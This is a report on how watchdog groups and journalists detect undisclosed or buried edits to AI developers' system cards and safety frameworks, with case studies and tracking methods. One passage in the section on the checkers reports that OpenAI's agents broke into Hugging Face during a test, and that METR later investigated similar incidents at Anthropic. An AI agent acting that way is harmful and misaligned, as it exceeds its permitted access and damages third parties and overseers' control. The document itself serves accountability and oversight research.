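# Outside watchdog groups and the transparency of AI developers' safety documentation

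## What do AI developers publish about safety, and who checks it?

Companies that build large AI models publish safety documents that explain how they tested a model, what risks they found and what they will do if a future model proves dangerous. Most of these documents began as voluntary promises that the developer writes, keeps on its own website and can edit at any time. A fairly small number of outsiders read the documents, compare successive versions, and complain in public when a developer breaks or drops a promise. Some are journalists or individual writers. Others work in watchdog groups, organisations outside both the developers and government that check what developers publish and do against what they promised.

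### System cards and safety frameworks

A system card is a report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards that the developer publishes with the model. Some developers call it a model card. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes its cards on its Transparency Hub, the part of its website about its voluntary commitments. The cards include the model's capabilities and benchmark scores, its known limitations and potential risks, some information on training, and the results of safety evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). Anthropic has committed to publishing a card, or an addendum to an earlier one, with each new model family.

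These reports can be long, and important details may appear far into them. For example, in its report on GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, OpenAI classed the model as "High" in cybersecurity capability, the first of its models to get that grade, and wrote in the introduction that it was activating the corresponding safeguards. Brittney Gallagher points out in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that OpenAI conceded on page 29 that the safeguards might not appear to meet the standard its own policy required.

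That policy is a safety framework, a standing document in which a developer names dangerous capabilities, sets thresholds for them and specifies the safeguards each threshold requires. OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches the "High" threshold when it gives a novice (anyone with a basic technical background in the field) meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the novice could have managed with the tools of 2021. It reaches "Critical" when it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or when, once connected to equipment, it could carry out the whole engineering or synthesis cycle for a biological threat without human intervention. OpenAI promises not to release a High model until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. For a Critical model, it promises such safeguards during development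 as well, whether or not it plans a release.

An outsider needs both documents to judge whether the developer applied its own rule, because the framework contains the rule and the system card contains the test results.

The passages from OpenAI's framework appear in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares the twelve frameworks that developers had published by December 2025. METR is a research nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. All twelve companies describe deployment safeguards, some form of accountability and a procedure for updating the policy. Only nine set capability thresholds. Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA do not, which leaves outsiders much less to check because they have no threshold to compare a model against. Nine companies state when they would halt a deployment, and eight state when they would halt development.

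A developer may also keep more than one framework, so anyone checking whether it has kept a commitment must first find out which document contains it. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023 and still describes it as voluntary. In December 2025 it added a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it uses to comply with SB 53, a California transparency law in force since January 2026. OpenAI already had a Preparedness Framework when it published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to meet California and EU requirements. Anthropic also issues Risk Reports every three to six months, in which it explains whether it thinks it should keep developing and deploying its systems given the risks.

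### What the companies promised

Most of the general promises about these documents appear in two government-brokered lists. The first is a White House list from July 2023, which seven companies joined: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents based at Georgetown University, preserves the White House fact sheet naming them as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. Eight more companies joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

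The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists all eight commitments. The sixth commits companies to publishing a report for every significant new model they release to the public. The report, which is roughly a system card, should cover the safety evaluations they ran, limitations that affect what the model is fit for, effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing.

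The commitments have large qualifications. Companies need to report on dangerous capabilities only as far as they can responsibly do so in public. The commitments also apply only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and GPT-4 and Claude 2 are among the examples given of that frontier. If "current" means July 2023, nearly every major model since counts, but if it means the time of each model's release, a company whose best model trails a rival's would not have to report. The companies also intended the commitments to lapse once regulation on substantially the same issues came into force.

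The White House list contains nothing about safety frameworks because no developer had published one yet. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen organisations, including Meta, Mistral AI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024). They promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, gives the deadline as 10 February 2025. METR counts four later signatories.

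It is worth keeping three promises apart here, since a company can keep one and break another:

- **To publish.** Both lists contain this promise. The White House signatories owe reports on models, and the Seoul signatories owe a framework as well.
- **To obey what they publish.** Only the Seoul signatories promised this. They agreed to adhere to their commitments on risk assessment, thresholds and mitigation, and to go on developing or deploying a model only if they assess that the remaining risk would stay below their thresholds. In the extreme case they would not develop or deploy it at all. The companies set the thresholds and make the assessment themselves.
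- **To announce changes.** This too comes from Seoul. The signatories accepted that their approaches "may evolve in the future" and agreed to be open about it, "including their reasons, through public updates".

The signatories promised to announce changes but set no deadline or format, so a blog post, a line in a version history or an interview might each count as a public update. The promise concerns a company's approach to managing risk, which plainly includes a rewritten threshold but probably not a test result that a developer changes in a system card six weeks after launch. The White House list has no clause on changes, so neither list contains a clear promise to disclose edits to system cards.

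### Announced, buried and undisclosed changes

Developers often revise these documents, and they have good reasons to. Evaluation methods improve, typos need fixing, and a threshold that made sense in 2023 may be too vague to apply to a 2026 model. Outsiders want to know whether developers disclose these changes.

In an announced change, the developer declares the change and explains it. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its RSP and dropped the commitment to pause development when it could not meet its own safety thresholds. Critics disliked the new policy, but Anthropic had disclosed the change itself and explained its reasons publicly. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, defended the decision in an interview with Time, which Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* quotes.

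A buried change is an edit that the developer records somewhere public but leaves out of the announcement or summary of changes. Suppose a company deletes a safeguard, shows the deletion in a marked-up PDF, and then describes the new version in a blog post without mentioning the safeguard. The deletion is public, but few people will open the PDF and see it.

An undisclosed change is an edit that the developer neither announces nor records in the document or its version history. Around the start of March 2025, Anthropic removed several of its White House commitments from its Transparency Hub, apparently without notice. The Midas Project noticed the deletion, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark replied that the company still followed the commitments and was working on a fix (People of Color in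 Tech, 2025).

Clark's answer was easy to assess because Anthropic's page was not the only record of that promise. The White House had published the same text, and the US National Archives still keeps it online. The Seoul commitments are also on a government website, which has a changelog, a dated list of the publisher's changes. On the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the entry for 7 February 2025 records that new signatories were added, so readers who find that the page differs from an older copy can see when and why it changed.

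A safety framework is usually published only by the developer that wrote it. If the developer raises a threshold without notice, a model that would have breached the old version complies with the new one, and someone who reads the framework a month later cannot see that the company ever promised anything else. A developer can also revise a system card, replacing a number that customers and researchers had relied on. Most such edits are surely harmless, but a reader who has only the latest version cannot tell a corrected typing error from a deleted safeguard, so the promise can be checked only if somebody kept the earlier text.

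### The people who check

When the Seoul commitments came out, hardly anybody was checking developers' safety frameworks. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a May 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that people were satisfied if a company had a framework, and paid almost no attention to what the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google contained or whether the companies followed them.

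The Midas Project is the group whose work is closest to tracking documents. Tyler Johnston launched it as an advocacy organisation on 13 June 2024, and its first campaign targeted Cognition, a startup that makes coding agents (Johnston, 2024, *Announcing The Midas Project*). In late 2024 Johnston told potential donors on Manifund's *The Midas Project* page that he was the only full-time employee and had spent less than $25,000 since the summer. He had about $50,000 in the bank and in pending grants. His largest institutional grant was $31,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), and most of the other funding came from individuals. He had heard that some institutional funders found the work too adversarial, with too much legal and reputational risk. Those figures are nearly two years old, and the group had at least one more member of staff by February 2025. The group states on its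 donation page, *The Midas Project*, that it takes no direct corporate money from the companies it monitors and no donations from their leaders.

The Midas Project runs two trackers. Watchtower is a dashboard that lists changes to AI companies' safety policies and violations of those policies. The Seoul Tracker grades the sixteen original signatories of the Seoul commitments on whether they published a safety framework and how good it is. The group was still active in 2026, when Gallagher used Watchtower's cases against Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

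AI Lab Watch began on 30 April 2024, a few weeks before the Midas Project, and was even smaller. In *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, Zach Stein-Perlman (2024) described it as unincorporated, unfunded and "just me". He listed actions that developers should take for safety and scored the companies on them. On a companion site, he analysed the safety claims in individual system cards in detail and challenged the companies over particular evaluations. The project now looks dormant. Reletter's *AI Lab Watch* listing shows twenty issues of its newsletter, the last from September 2025.

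Several organisations grade companies periodically rather than tracking each edit to their safety documents. SaferAI, a nonprofit founded by Siméon Campos, rates the maturity of companies' risk management. It published its first ratings in October 2024 and a second round in 2025; whether it has rated anyone since is unclear. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit whose president is the MIT professor Max Tegmark, runs a larger assessment. A panel of AI academics and governance experts reviews public material and companies' answers to a questionnaire. Fortune (2025) reported that five of the eight companies answered the questionnaire for the December 2025 edition. The institute's latest edition, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), covers six domains, including safety frameworks, and its survey has 34 questions, nearly half of them on whistleblowing. In July 2026, Axios' *AI companies retreat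 from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the index's finding that the largest developers had weakened key commitments. Researchers at Stanford and other universities publish similar scorecards.

METR is harder to classify because it both advises developers and evaluates them. It introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and it has written example drafts and offers advice to developers working on a policy, according to its *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It also compares the finished frameworks, and Anthropic names it among the outside organisations that have tested its models. In the summer of 2026 METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, documented how OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, and by October METR was investigating similar incidents at Anthropic. This work gives METR information that readers of published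 documents can't get, but it also makes METR somewhat dependent on the companies, which still have considerable control over what outsiders can see, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes. METR still uses its position to criticise them. In October 2026 it questioned the methodology of an Anthropic risk report while agreeing that the risk was low, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

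Mowshowitz, the most prolific of the independent writers, covers system cards and policies at length, often within days of publication. He and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, both examined OpenAI's claim that its Preparedness Framework was ambiguous on the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, and concluded that the framework was not ambiguous. Journalists do less of this close reading, but they can bring a finding to many more people and ask a company's press office to respond.

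Some checking also comes from inside the companies. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, written in the autumn of 2026, Rob Wiblin counts objecting employees among those who hold developers to account, along with investigative journalists, outside experts and advocates. Mowshowitz quotes one such employee, David Robinson, at length in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. Robinson led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with each major launch, including the one for its GPT-6 Astra model. He resigned in the autumn of 2026 and said that the companies building this technology "aren't being nearly careful enough".

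## How does an outside group detect a change in a safety document?

To detect a change, someone has to save a copy of the document before the developer edits it, then fetch the document again later and compare the two. People have done this with other kinds of web page for years. In 2009 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, ran a site that tracked 44 website policies and highlighted changes to them, as Simon Willison noted in *TOSBack*. The Environmental Data and Governance Initiative's *Web Monitoring Project* (2017) does the same for tens of thousands of government web pages. Its software saves dated copies of each page, picks out those that differ from the previous copy, and tries to rank the differences. Volunteers and experts then review the remaining changes and write reports, which journalists publicize.

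A group that follows AI safety documents needs roughly the same steps, and should also ask the developer about a change before reporting it. ConductAtlas, a subscription business with a free public archive, is the tracker whose workings are easiest to inspect. It mostly follows terms of service and privacy policies, but it also covers system cards and safety frameworks. It publishes many of its comparisons, along with corrections of its mistakes.

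### Fetching and storing the document

The group first lists the web addresses to watch, which takes care because one document can have several. In 2025, OpenAI published an addendum to its GPT-5 system card about how the model responds to people in distress. The addendum has a short page on OpenAI's main website, a full text on its deployment-safety site, and a PDF. An edit to one of them might not appear in the other two.

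Developers also publish updates as new documents. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, and its *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) each have their own page. A program that checks only the original card will miss both, so the group also has to monitor the pages where a developer lists its documents.

Next, a program fetches every address on a schedule. ConductAtlas does this daily, according to *How the archive is captured and verified*. Many pages use scripts to fill in their content after loading, so ConductAtlas opens those in a headless browser (a normal browser that runs without a window) and saves the result once the scripts have run. It stores the raw HTML or PDF with the time, the address and the server's response headers, and adds a link to an independent archive where one exists.

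A small group can do much of this monitoring without writing software. MuckRock's *Klaxon Cloud* is a free version of a tool that the Marshall Project, a criminal-justice newsroom, released in 2016. The user selects a page, or part of one, and gets an email when it changes, with a link to a new snapshot in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine.

### What a hash proves

ConductAtlas also computes a hash for each version, which is a short string that a program calculates from the file. SHA-256, the function ConductAtlas uses, gives 256 bits, or 64 letters and digits, whether the file has one page or a thousand. The same file always gives the same hash. If someone changes a comma, the hash is completely different, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that matches the first one's hash.

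In everyday use, comparing hashes saves work. If today's hash matches yesterday's, the file is the same, and ConductAtlas logs the visit without storing a new version. If the hashes differ, it compares the texts.

A hash can also serve as evidence that a group hasn't altered its copy of a document. Suppose a group publishes the hash of a system card on 1 June, the developer edits the card in July, and the group produces its June copy in August. Anyone can hash that copy, and if the result matches the published hash, the group hasn't altered the file since 1 June. This works only because other people could see the hash in June. A group that kept both the file and the hash on its own server could alter the file and calculate a new hash to match.

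A hash can't show that the developer ever served the file, because a document the group forged would match its own hash just as well. Perhaps a more likely problem is that the group might have saved an error page, a half-loaded page or a version meant for another country, and the hash would still match.

An independent copy makes the group's own copy much more credible. The Wayback Machine fetches a page directly from the developer's server and stores it under the date. If its copy contains the same sentence as the group's copy from that week, the developer can hardly claim that the group invented the sentence. The Wayback Machine doesn't visit every page every day, so a careful group asks it to save the page when the group first visits and again whenever something changes.

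If a tracker hashes the raw file, anyone with an identical copy can reproduce the hash, which may not be possible if it hashes extracted text. For its *Claude Sonnet 5 System Card* entry, ConductAtlas hashed the text it had extracted from Anthropic's PDF. It warns that the hash may not be reproducible because it did not record which version of its extraction software it used. Someone who downloads the identical PDF from another archive and hashes the file will get a different string, and can't tell from the mismatch whether the document has changed.

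### Comparing two versions

The group compares the old and new versions with a diff. Software extracts the text from the HTML or PDF, splits it into sentences, and finds the longest series of sentences that occur in both versions in the same order. It marks the remaining old sentences as removed and the remaining new ones as added. If a removed sentence closely resembles an added one, the software reports them as one modified sentence instead.

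A diff finds every difference in the extracted text, and most differences mean nothing. EDGI's examples of meaningless changes include a visitor counter, which by definition changes every time somebody opens the page, and a box of rotating news items. OpenAI's web page for the GPT-5 system card has a "Keep reading" box of this kind. ConductAtlas began watching the page on 6 July 2026, and its version list contains 20 changes by 30 September. Nine of them fall between 11 August and 9 September:

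| Date recorded | What differed from the previous version |
|---|---|
| 11 August | New link to a security article; the oldest link dropped off |
| 19 August | Two new links |
| 20 August | New link, on data retention |
| 21 August | Page title missing from the first line |
| 27 August | Title back; new link, on the Hugging Face incident; a browser message about video |
| 2 September | New link, on preparations for GPT-6 Astra |
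| 5 September | New link, on GPT-6 Astra's safety |
| 7 September | Two new links; the Hugging Face link dropped off |
| 9 September | Title missing again; two new links |

The next day, ConductAtlas' *OpenAI GPT-5 System Card* (2026) record showed the title again. Since the title keeps disappearing and returning, the cause is probably a quirk in the capture rather than an edit by OpenAI. All fifteen changes that ConductAtlas described up to 10 September concern the title or the links. For the five later changes, it gives only the number of modified sentences, which is one or two each time.

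The diffs show why the links kept setting off alerts. In the last real sentence on the page, OpenAI says it lacks definitive evidence that GPT-5 could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but is taking precautions anyway. The "Keep reading" list follows immediately and has no full stops, so the software treated it as part of that sentence. Whenever OpenAI published a new article, the software marked the most safety-relevant sentence on the page as modified. On 27 August the page also contained the message "Your browser does not support the video tag", which ends in a full stop, so ConductAtlas split the text there and counted a new fourteenth sentence.

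The larger problem is that ConductAtlas was monitoring a landing page of about 13 sentences, which includes a link labelled "Read the System Card". OpenAI keeps the full card, with its tables of test results, at a different address. If OpenAI changed a result there, the landing page would stay the same and ConductAtlas would record nothing. A subscriber following GPT-5's card through this page would have received nine false alarms in a month, and no warning if the card itself had changed.

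ConductAtlas has since corrected part of this. On 7 October 2026 it introduced extraction software that leaves out page titles, navigation and lists of related articles. It ran the software on its old captures and found that the two captures behind the 27 August record contained the same text. The next day it withdrew the record as "an artifact of how we read the page". It withdrew a September record for the GPT-5.5 card for the same reason.

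Groups that track many documents need filters like this. The GPT-5 page triggered twenty alerts in 86 days, or about one every four days. If all 789 documents that ConductAtlas says are in its archive triggered alerts that often, its staff would face some 180 a day. But filters can also hide changes that matter. A tracker that ignores page titles will miss a developer changing "Version 2" to "Version 3" in the title, and one that ignores punctuation will miss a comma that changes which models a rule applies to. The safest approach is to filter the alerts but keep the unfiltered files, so that somebody can apply a better rule later, as ConductAtlas did.

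### PDFs and the 251 modified sentences

Anthropic publishes its system cards as PDFs, which produce a different kind of noise when versions are compared. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 came out on 30 June. ConductAtlas compared captures from 8 and 14 July and, in its record *Anthropic — Claude Sonnet 5 System Card* (2026), reported one sentence added, one removed and 251 modified.

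ConductAtlas attributed nearly all of that number to spacing, punctuation and page numbering, and found no apparent change to the safety findings, so the number alone is a poor measure of how much of the card Anthropic rewrote two weeks after launch. The identifiable edit was a new changelog, with an entry dated 10 July about section 8.9.2. That section covers BrowseComp, a test of how well a model finds obscure information on the web, and the update gave outsiders instructions for reproducing the result through Anthropic's public API.

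A PDF stores characters at positions on a page, so extraction software has to work out where words, lines and sentences join up. If a developer inserts a changelog at the front, the text on later pages may shift. Page numbers and line breaks then fall in the middle of different sentences, and the software reports those sentences as modified even though nobody edited them. This probably accounts for many of the 251 sentences reported as modified.

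Readers can't confirm the figure of 251 from the tracker, because ConductAtlas offers no side-by-side view of the two versions and explains that PDFs "cannot be text-compared". It must have compared some extracted text to get that number. By mid-October, ConductAtlas stated on its page for the card that it had recorded no change to the document since it began capturing it. The count is best read as the number of differences between two extractions, which is very weak evidence of how much Anthropic edited.

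An outside group can detect changes by comparing plain-text copies of different versions of a document. Plain text has no page numbers or layout, so a diff contains mostly real edits, provided that whoever converts the PDFs does it the same way each time. A third party hosts a plain-text copy of Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on GitHub.

### Deciding whether a change matters

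After filtering, a person has to read the remaining changes, and EDGI expects that it will always need analysts for this. In its example of a meaningful change, somebody had systematically replaced "impact" with "effect" on a website. The words are close in meaning, but "impact" is stronger, and EDGI read the replacement as an effort to weaken the language. A program that scores changes by how much text they alter would rank this one near the bottom.

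Anthropic's revision of the Fable 5 card on 11 June 2026, two days after release, mixed trivial edits with important ones. *System Card* (2026) opens with a changelog. Anthropic changed British spellings to American ones, such as "behaviour" to "behavior". It also changed a safeguard meant to stop people using Fable 5 to develop rival frontier models. The new version hands such requests to an Opus model. Anthropic cut a footnote about the model's alignment under the earlier safeguard, and deleted the word "further" from one section to make clear that the safeguard no longer differed in kind from the others. Someone skimming a diff could easily miss that deletion among hundreds of spelling changes, but Anthropic listed it in the changelog with the section number.

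Reviewers mainly look for edits that change a threshold, a required safeguard, a test result or which models a rule covers. A change from "will" to "may" in a promise to halt deployment deserves more attention than a new ten-page appendix.

Trackers increasingly ask language models to do the first reading. ConductAtlas uses Anthropic's Claude models to help rate severity, and warns that the ratings contain errors. Its GPT-5 records show what kind of errors to expect in the accompanying summaries:

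- On 11 August the summary named the wrong link as the one OpenAI had replaced. The link it named is present in both versions.
- On 19 August the summary gave one article a publication date ten days in the future, having apparently confused July with August.
- On 7 September the summary began with the claim that OpenAI had removed a reference to a security incident, the Hugging Face break-in. Anyone reading only that line might suspect a cover-up. The diff shows that two newer articles had pushed two older ones out of the "Keep reading" box.

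All three records had a correct severity rating of "low", so the mistakes did little harm. A low rating on a changed threshold would do more harm, because subscribers who sort by severity might never open the record.

ConductAtlas had more trouble with the Sonnet 5 card. Its machine-written summary gives the model's name as "Claude Sonnet 4.5". ConductAtlas had also published individual clauses from the card, at least one of them with a "High" severity rating and the label "Hash verified". It later took down all of these clauses, explaining that seven contained quotations that appear in none of its captures. A valid hash on the stored file can't show that a quotation comes from that file, so the reviewer has to search the stored text for the exact words.

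The diff also doesn't show whether the developer disclosed the edit. Before calling an edit undisclosed, the group has to check the document's changelog, its version history and the developer's announcements, and find no mention of it. Anthropic disclosed the Sonnet 5 edit in the changelog.

### Asking the developer and publishing

Before publishing, the group should ask the developer whether the change was deliberate. The developer may explain that the website had a fault, point to an announcement the group overlooked, or promise to fix the page, as Anthropic did with the White House commitments missing from its Transparency Hub. But the developer can also restore the old text within minutes, so the group should save the edited page in an independent archive before sending the email.

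When the group publishes its finding, it should include both versions in full, a diff that highlights the change, and links to independent copies. Cropped screenshots are much weaker evidence, because a sentence that vanished from one section may have moved to another. The group should also give the times of the last capture with the old wording and the first with the new, since the edit happened between them and the date of detection is only the end of that interval.

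### Changes that a tracker misses

Comparing saved copies of a file can miss an edit, because a developer may upload a corrected PDF at a new address and leave the old file in place. The address of Anthropic's Fable 5 card contains a long identifier, and a program that watched only that file could keep getting the same hash indefinitely while readers followed a link to a newer one. For Sonnet 5, ConductAtlas watches a short address on Anthropic's website, which works better as long as Anthropic keeps pointing it at the current version.

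Pages that load content with scripts can cause a group's software to report a change that didn't happen or miss one that did. One of ConductAtlas' records for OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework lists the removal of a loading indicator, probably because one of the two captures was taken before the page finished loading. Text extraction can also lose content. A text capture of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) has a "Change log" heading with no entries and several table captions with no numbers, so an edit to one of the missing tables would not appear in the capture. A group can catch such gaps by occasionally checking that the stored text still contains what a reader sees in a browser, especially the tables, which contain the test results.

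Some websites block automated visitors. ConductAtlas promises to check daily "where we can", and Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks the terms of online services, asks volunteers to help restore terms that its software can no longer collect. A tracker needs to log failed visits separately so that readers can tell a month when it was blocked from one when the developer changed nothing. If it stores the error page as a new version, it may report that the developer deleted the whole document.

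A program that checks a page once a day at midnight will also miss an edit made in the morning and reversed that afternoon. Open Terms Archive checks twice a day, which makes such misses less likely but still possible. Even an ordinary edit can be hard to date. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 changelog entry is dated 10 July, but ConductAtlas detected the new version on 14 July. Either Anthropic posted the file some days after the date in the entry, or the tracker missed it for four days.

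A website can also show different text to readers in different countries. Open Terms Archive states where each collection's server is located, such as Bremen in Germany for its EU collection on generative AI, so readers know which country's version they are seeing.

An older model's score in its own system card can differ slightly from its score in its successor's card even if neither card has been edited and both scores were reported honestly. OpenAI warns in the GPT-5.6 card that its comparison figures come from the latest versions of earlier models and may differ from those it published at launch.

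Given these gaps, people who know the documents well remain useful, because they can notice that a number has changed whatever web address it appears at. When OpenAI raised some of GPT-6 Astra's published evaluation scores, journalists spotted it, according to Fortune (2026).

### Watchtower, Transparency Hub and other trackers

The Midas Project's Watchtower is the tracker most directly aimed at AI companies' safety promises, and somebody chooses which changes it lists. On its homepage, *Holding The Hyperscalers Accountable*, the group doesn't explain how it makes that choice, how often it checks each page, or what software it uses. An entry is therefore only as strong as the evidence attached to it, and the lack of an entry doesn't prove that a document stayed the same.

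Harvard's Transparency Hub is much larger and more automated. The Applied Social Media Lab (2026), part of the university's Berkman Klein Center, released it on 11 March 2026 with more than 20,000 documents from over 300 technology and social media companies. Software detects and downloads updated policies, and an AI system checks the quality of the new copies. Users can search old and current versions and view two side by side. In July the lab released the code (*Transparency Hub is now open source*, 2026) and encouraged people in other countries to adapt it, since the collection mainly covers American platforms and documents aimed at American users.

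The lab says the collection contains terms of service, privacy policies and community guidelines, and doesn't mention system cards or safety frameworks. Anyone who wanted to follow those documents could reuse the code, but would have to add the documents' addresses and handle long PDFs full of tables, which are harder to compare than a privacy policy.

Open Terms Archive has the same focus. Its current EU collection, which began in November 2025, covers 12 generative AI services and 56 sets of terms. An earlier collection, started at the Sciences Po law clinic in Paris and later passed to volunteers, covered 48 services and 141 sets of terms from September 2023 until December 2025. ConductAtlas includes safety frameworks in its *AI governance observatory*, which spans 59 AI platforms, though the GPT-5 page shows that the tracker doesn't necessarily read every system card on its list.

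The tools for this work exist, and several are free. It is harder to find someone who will use them to track the right few dozen documents, keep them running and read the results.

### How developers can make checking easy

An outside group trying to detect a change spends nearly all of its effort guessing at things the developer already knows. The developer has every version of its own document and can publish them.

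The simplest way for a developer to help is to keep the current version at a fixed address and archive each earlier version at its own address. Outsiders can then download the old and new files and compare them, even if they saved nothing beforehand. OpenAI partly does this when it publishes a model update as a new document, because the original card stays in place, but readers still need a list that connects the two.

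An outside group can use a developer's changelog to find what changed. Anthropic's changelogs list even very small changes, with the date and often the section. The 10 October 2025 entry in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 records only a correction to the first author's name in a footnote. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card has a changelog and also marks new material in the text. A passage on automated attacks against the model begins "Added August 3, 2026", which shows that it wasn't there at launch on 9 July.

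However, the developer writes the changelog and can leave things out. Anthropic's Fable 5 log contains the entry "Minor formatting corrections and standardization". This is surely accurate, but a reader would need the previous version to be certain that the entry doesn't cover other changes. A marked-up comparison, with deletions struck through and additions underlined, removes most of the doubt. For a long document, it works best with a short summary of the important deletions.

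Developers could also publish the hash of each version on the day they release it. Anthropic already does something similar for security findings. *About this dashboard* explains how to check the full record of a finding, including its discovery time and severity, against a hash. An outsider's hash alone cannot show that a developer issued a particular system card, but if a stored copy matched a hash the developer had published, the developer could not deny having issued that text.

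## Which changes were made without notice, and how were they found?

Journalists and critics have described four changes to AI developers' published documents as "quiet". Anthropic made three of them between October 2024 and May 2025, and OpenAI made one in September 2026. The word fits some better than others. Anthropic deleted promises from its Transparency Hub and OpenAI altered test scores in the launch post for GPT-6 Astra, both apparently without notice. Anthropic disclosed the removal of another promise, about a safety level called ASL-4, in a marked-up PDF, where it was easy to miss. When Anthropic loosened a security standard, it published the change with its reasons, and critics objected mainly to the timing.

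### The White House commitments on Anthropic's website

Swift (2024) reported in *Anthropic publishes voluntary commitments hub in effort to spur standard-setting dialogue* that Anthropic opened its hub in November 2024 with 72 promises it had made over the previous 16 months. That period began in July 2023, when the company joined the White House list. Its policy chief presented the hub as a way to "walk the walk" and hoped it would start a discussion of standards for other developers.

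In March 2025, the Midas Project reported on X that Anthropic had deleted commitments from its website, including promises to share information about managing AI risks across the industry and to research bias and discrimination. Promises about AI-generated sexual images remained. People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) doesn't explain how the group spotted the deletions.

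When Jack Clark promised a fix, he wrote that the edit "isn't a change in substance" and admitted it had caused confusion. People of Color in Tech took this to mean that the removal was unintentional, but Clark could also have been describing a deliberate reorganisation of the page that went further than Anthropic intended. He didn't claim that Anthropic had given notice, so nobody seems to dispute that the change was undisclosed.

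The timing made people suspicious because President Trump had recently revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI, and several technology companies had removed language about diversity from their websites. But the change of president didn't end the commitments. The signatories had meant to keep them until regulation took their place, and the United States had no binding rules for frontier models in the spring of 2025.

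Anthropic did put the 2023 White House commitments back, at least by name. In the hub's edition of 28 August 2025, Anthropic lists them fourth among eight sets of voluntary commitments. The rest of the hub describes the company's practices by theme, and most sections end with a line naming the related commitments. Those lines cite the Seoul commitments, a G7 code of conduct and several others, but not the White House commitments. The same is true of the edition that Anthropic updated on 23 July 2026. Readers therefore have to work out from the descriptions what Anthropic does to keep a particular White House promise.

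The dates on the hub don't show when the fix came. Anthropic keeps an archived edition that lists the White House commitments and is marked "Last updated Nov 19, 2024". That edition describes the Anthropic Economic Index, which the company launched in February 2025, so somebody edited the page more than two months after the marked date. The addition was harmless, but anyone who trusted the date would conclude that the text was older than the deletion, when it could be from just before the deletion or from after the fix.

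### The promise to define ASL-4

Anthropic's RSP originally sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, each with stricter safeguards than the one below. In the first version, from September 2023, Anthropic defined ASL-2 for its systems at the time and ASL-3 for the next level of risk. It also promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". The order matters because a company that already has an ASL-3 model and wants to sell it has a reason to define ASL-4 so that the model falls short of it.

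On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections. The company could not rule out that the model would help novices build biological weapons. The journalist Garrison Lovely compared the release with the 2023 promise and found no public definition of ASL-4 in the current policy. He published the finding the same day in his newsletter, Obsolete, under the title *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*.

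Anthropic had already removed the promise when Lovely reported on it. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision, which redefined the levels as increasingly strict sets of safeguards and no longer required Anthropic to define future levels in advance. A reader of the article was more exact, saying that Anthropic had replaced the promise with one to revise its thresholds once it reached a new level. If the October 2024 date is right, Lovely reported the removal about seven months after it happened. He found it because the condition in the old promise had just been met.

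Anthropic's other answers dealt with disclosure and whether it had broken the promise at all. It keeps past versions of the policy on its website, with descriptions of the major changes. The main version history didn't mention this deletion, but a marked-up PDF linked from the same page did, and Obsolete updated the article to say so. The reader thought the article should go further, because Anthropic had recorded the change at the end of version 2.1 of the policy and in the history of version 2.2, though less explicitly on the website. Both sides can be right, because Anthropic disclosed the change but buried it by leaving it out of the summary that most people would read.

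After publication, Anthropic also objected that its current policy did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely replied that the original promise was to set the thresholds and also specify "warning sign evaluations" before training an ASL-3 model. These tests would show whether a model was getting close to the thresholds. The current policy had only the thresholds, in general terms. Anthropic's answer weakens the headline, since some definition of ASL-4 existed. But Anthropic announced with the release that it had ruled out the need for ASL-4 safeguards, and without the missing tests, outsiders couldn't tell what result would have led it to decide they were needed.

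Lovely asked what a commitment is worth if a company can withdraw it without public scrutiny. The spokesperson denied that Anthropic could change the policy at any time. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic set up to hold itself accountable. This procedure probably prevents careless edits, but the board can still approve a deletion without anyone outside the company hearing about it. Lovely suggested that Anthropic clearly flag any change important enough to need the Trust's involvement.

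Anthropic has since replaced the whole policy, in the openly announced rewrite of February 2026.

### The security standard for ASL-3

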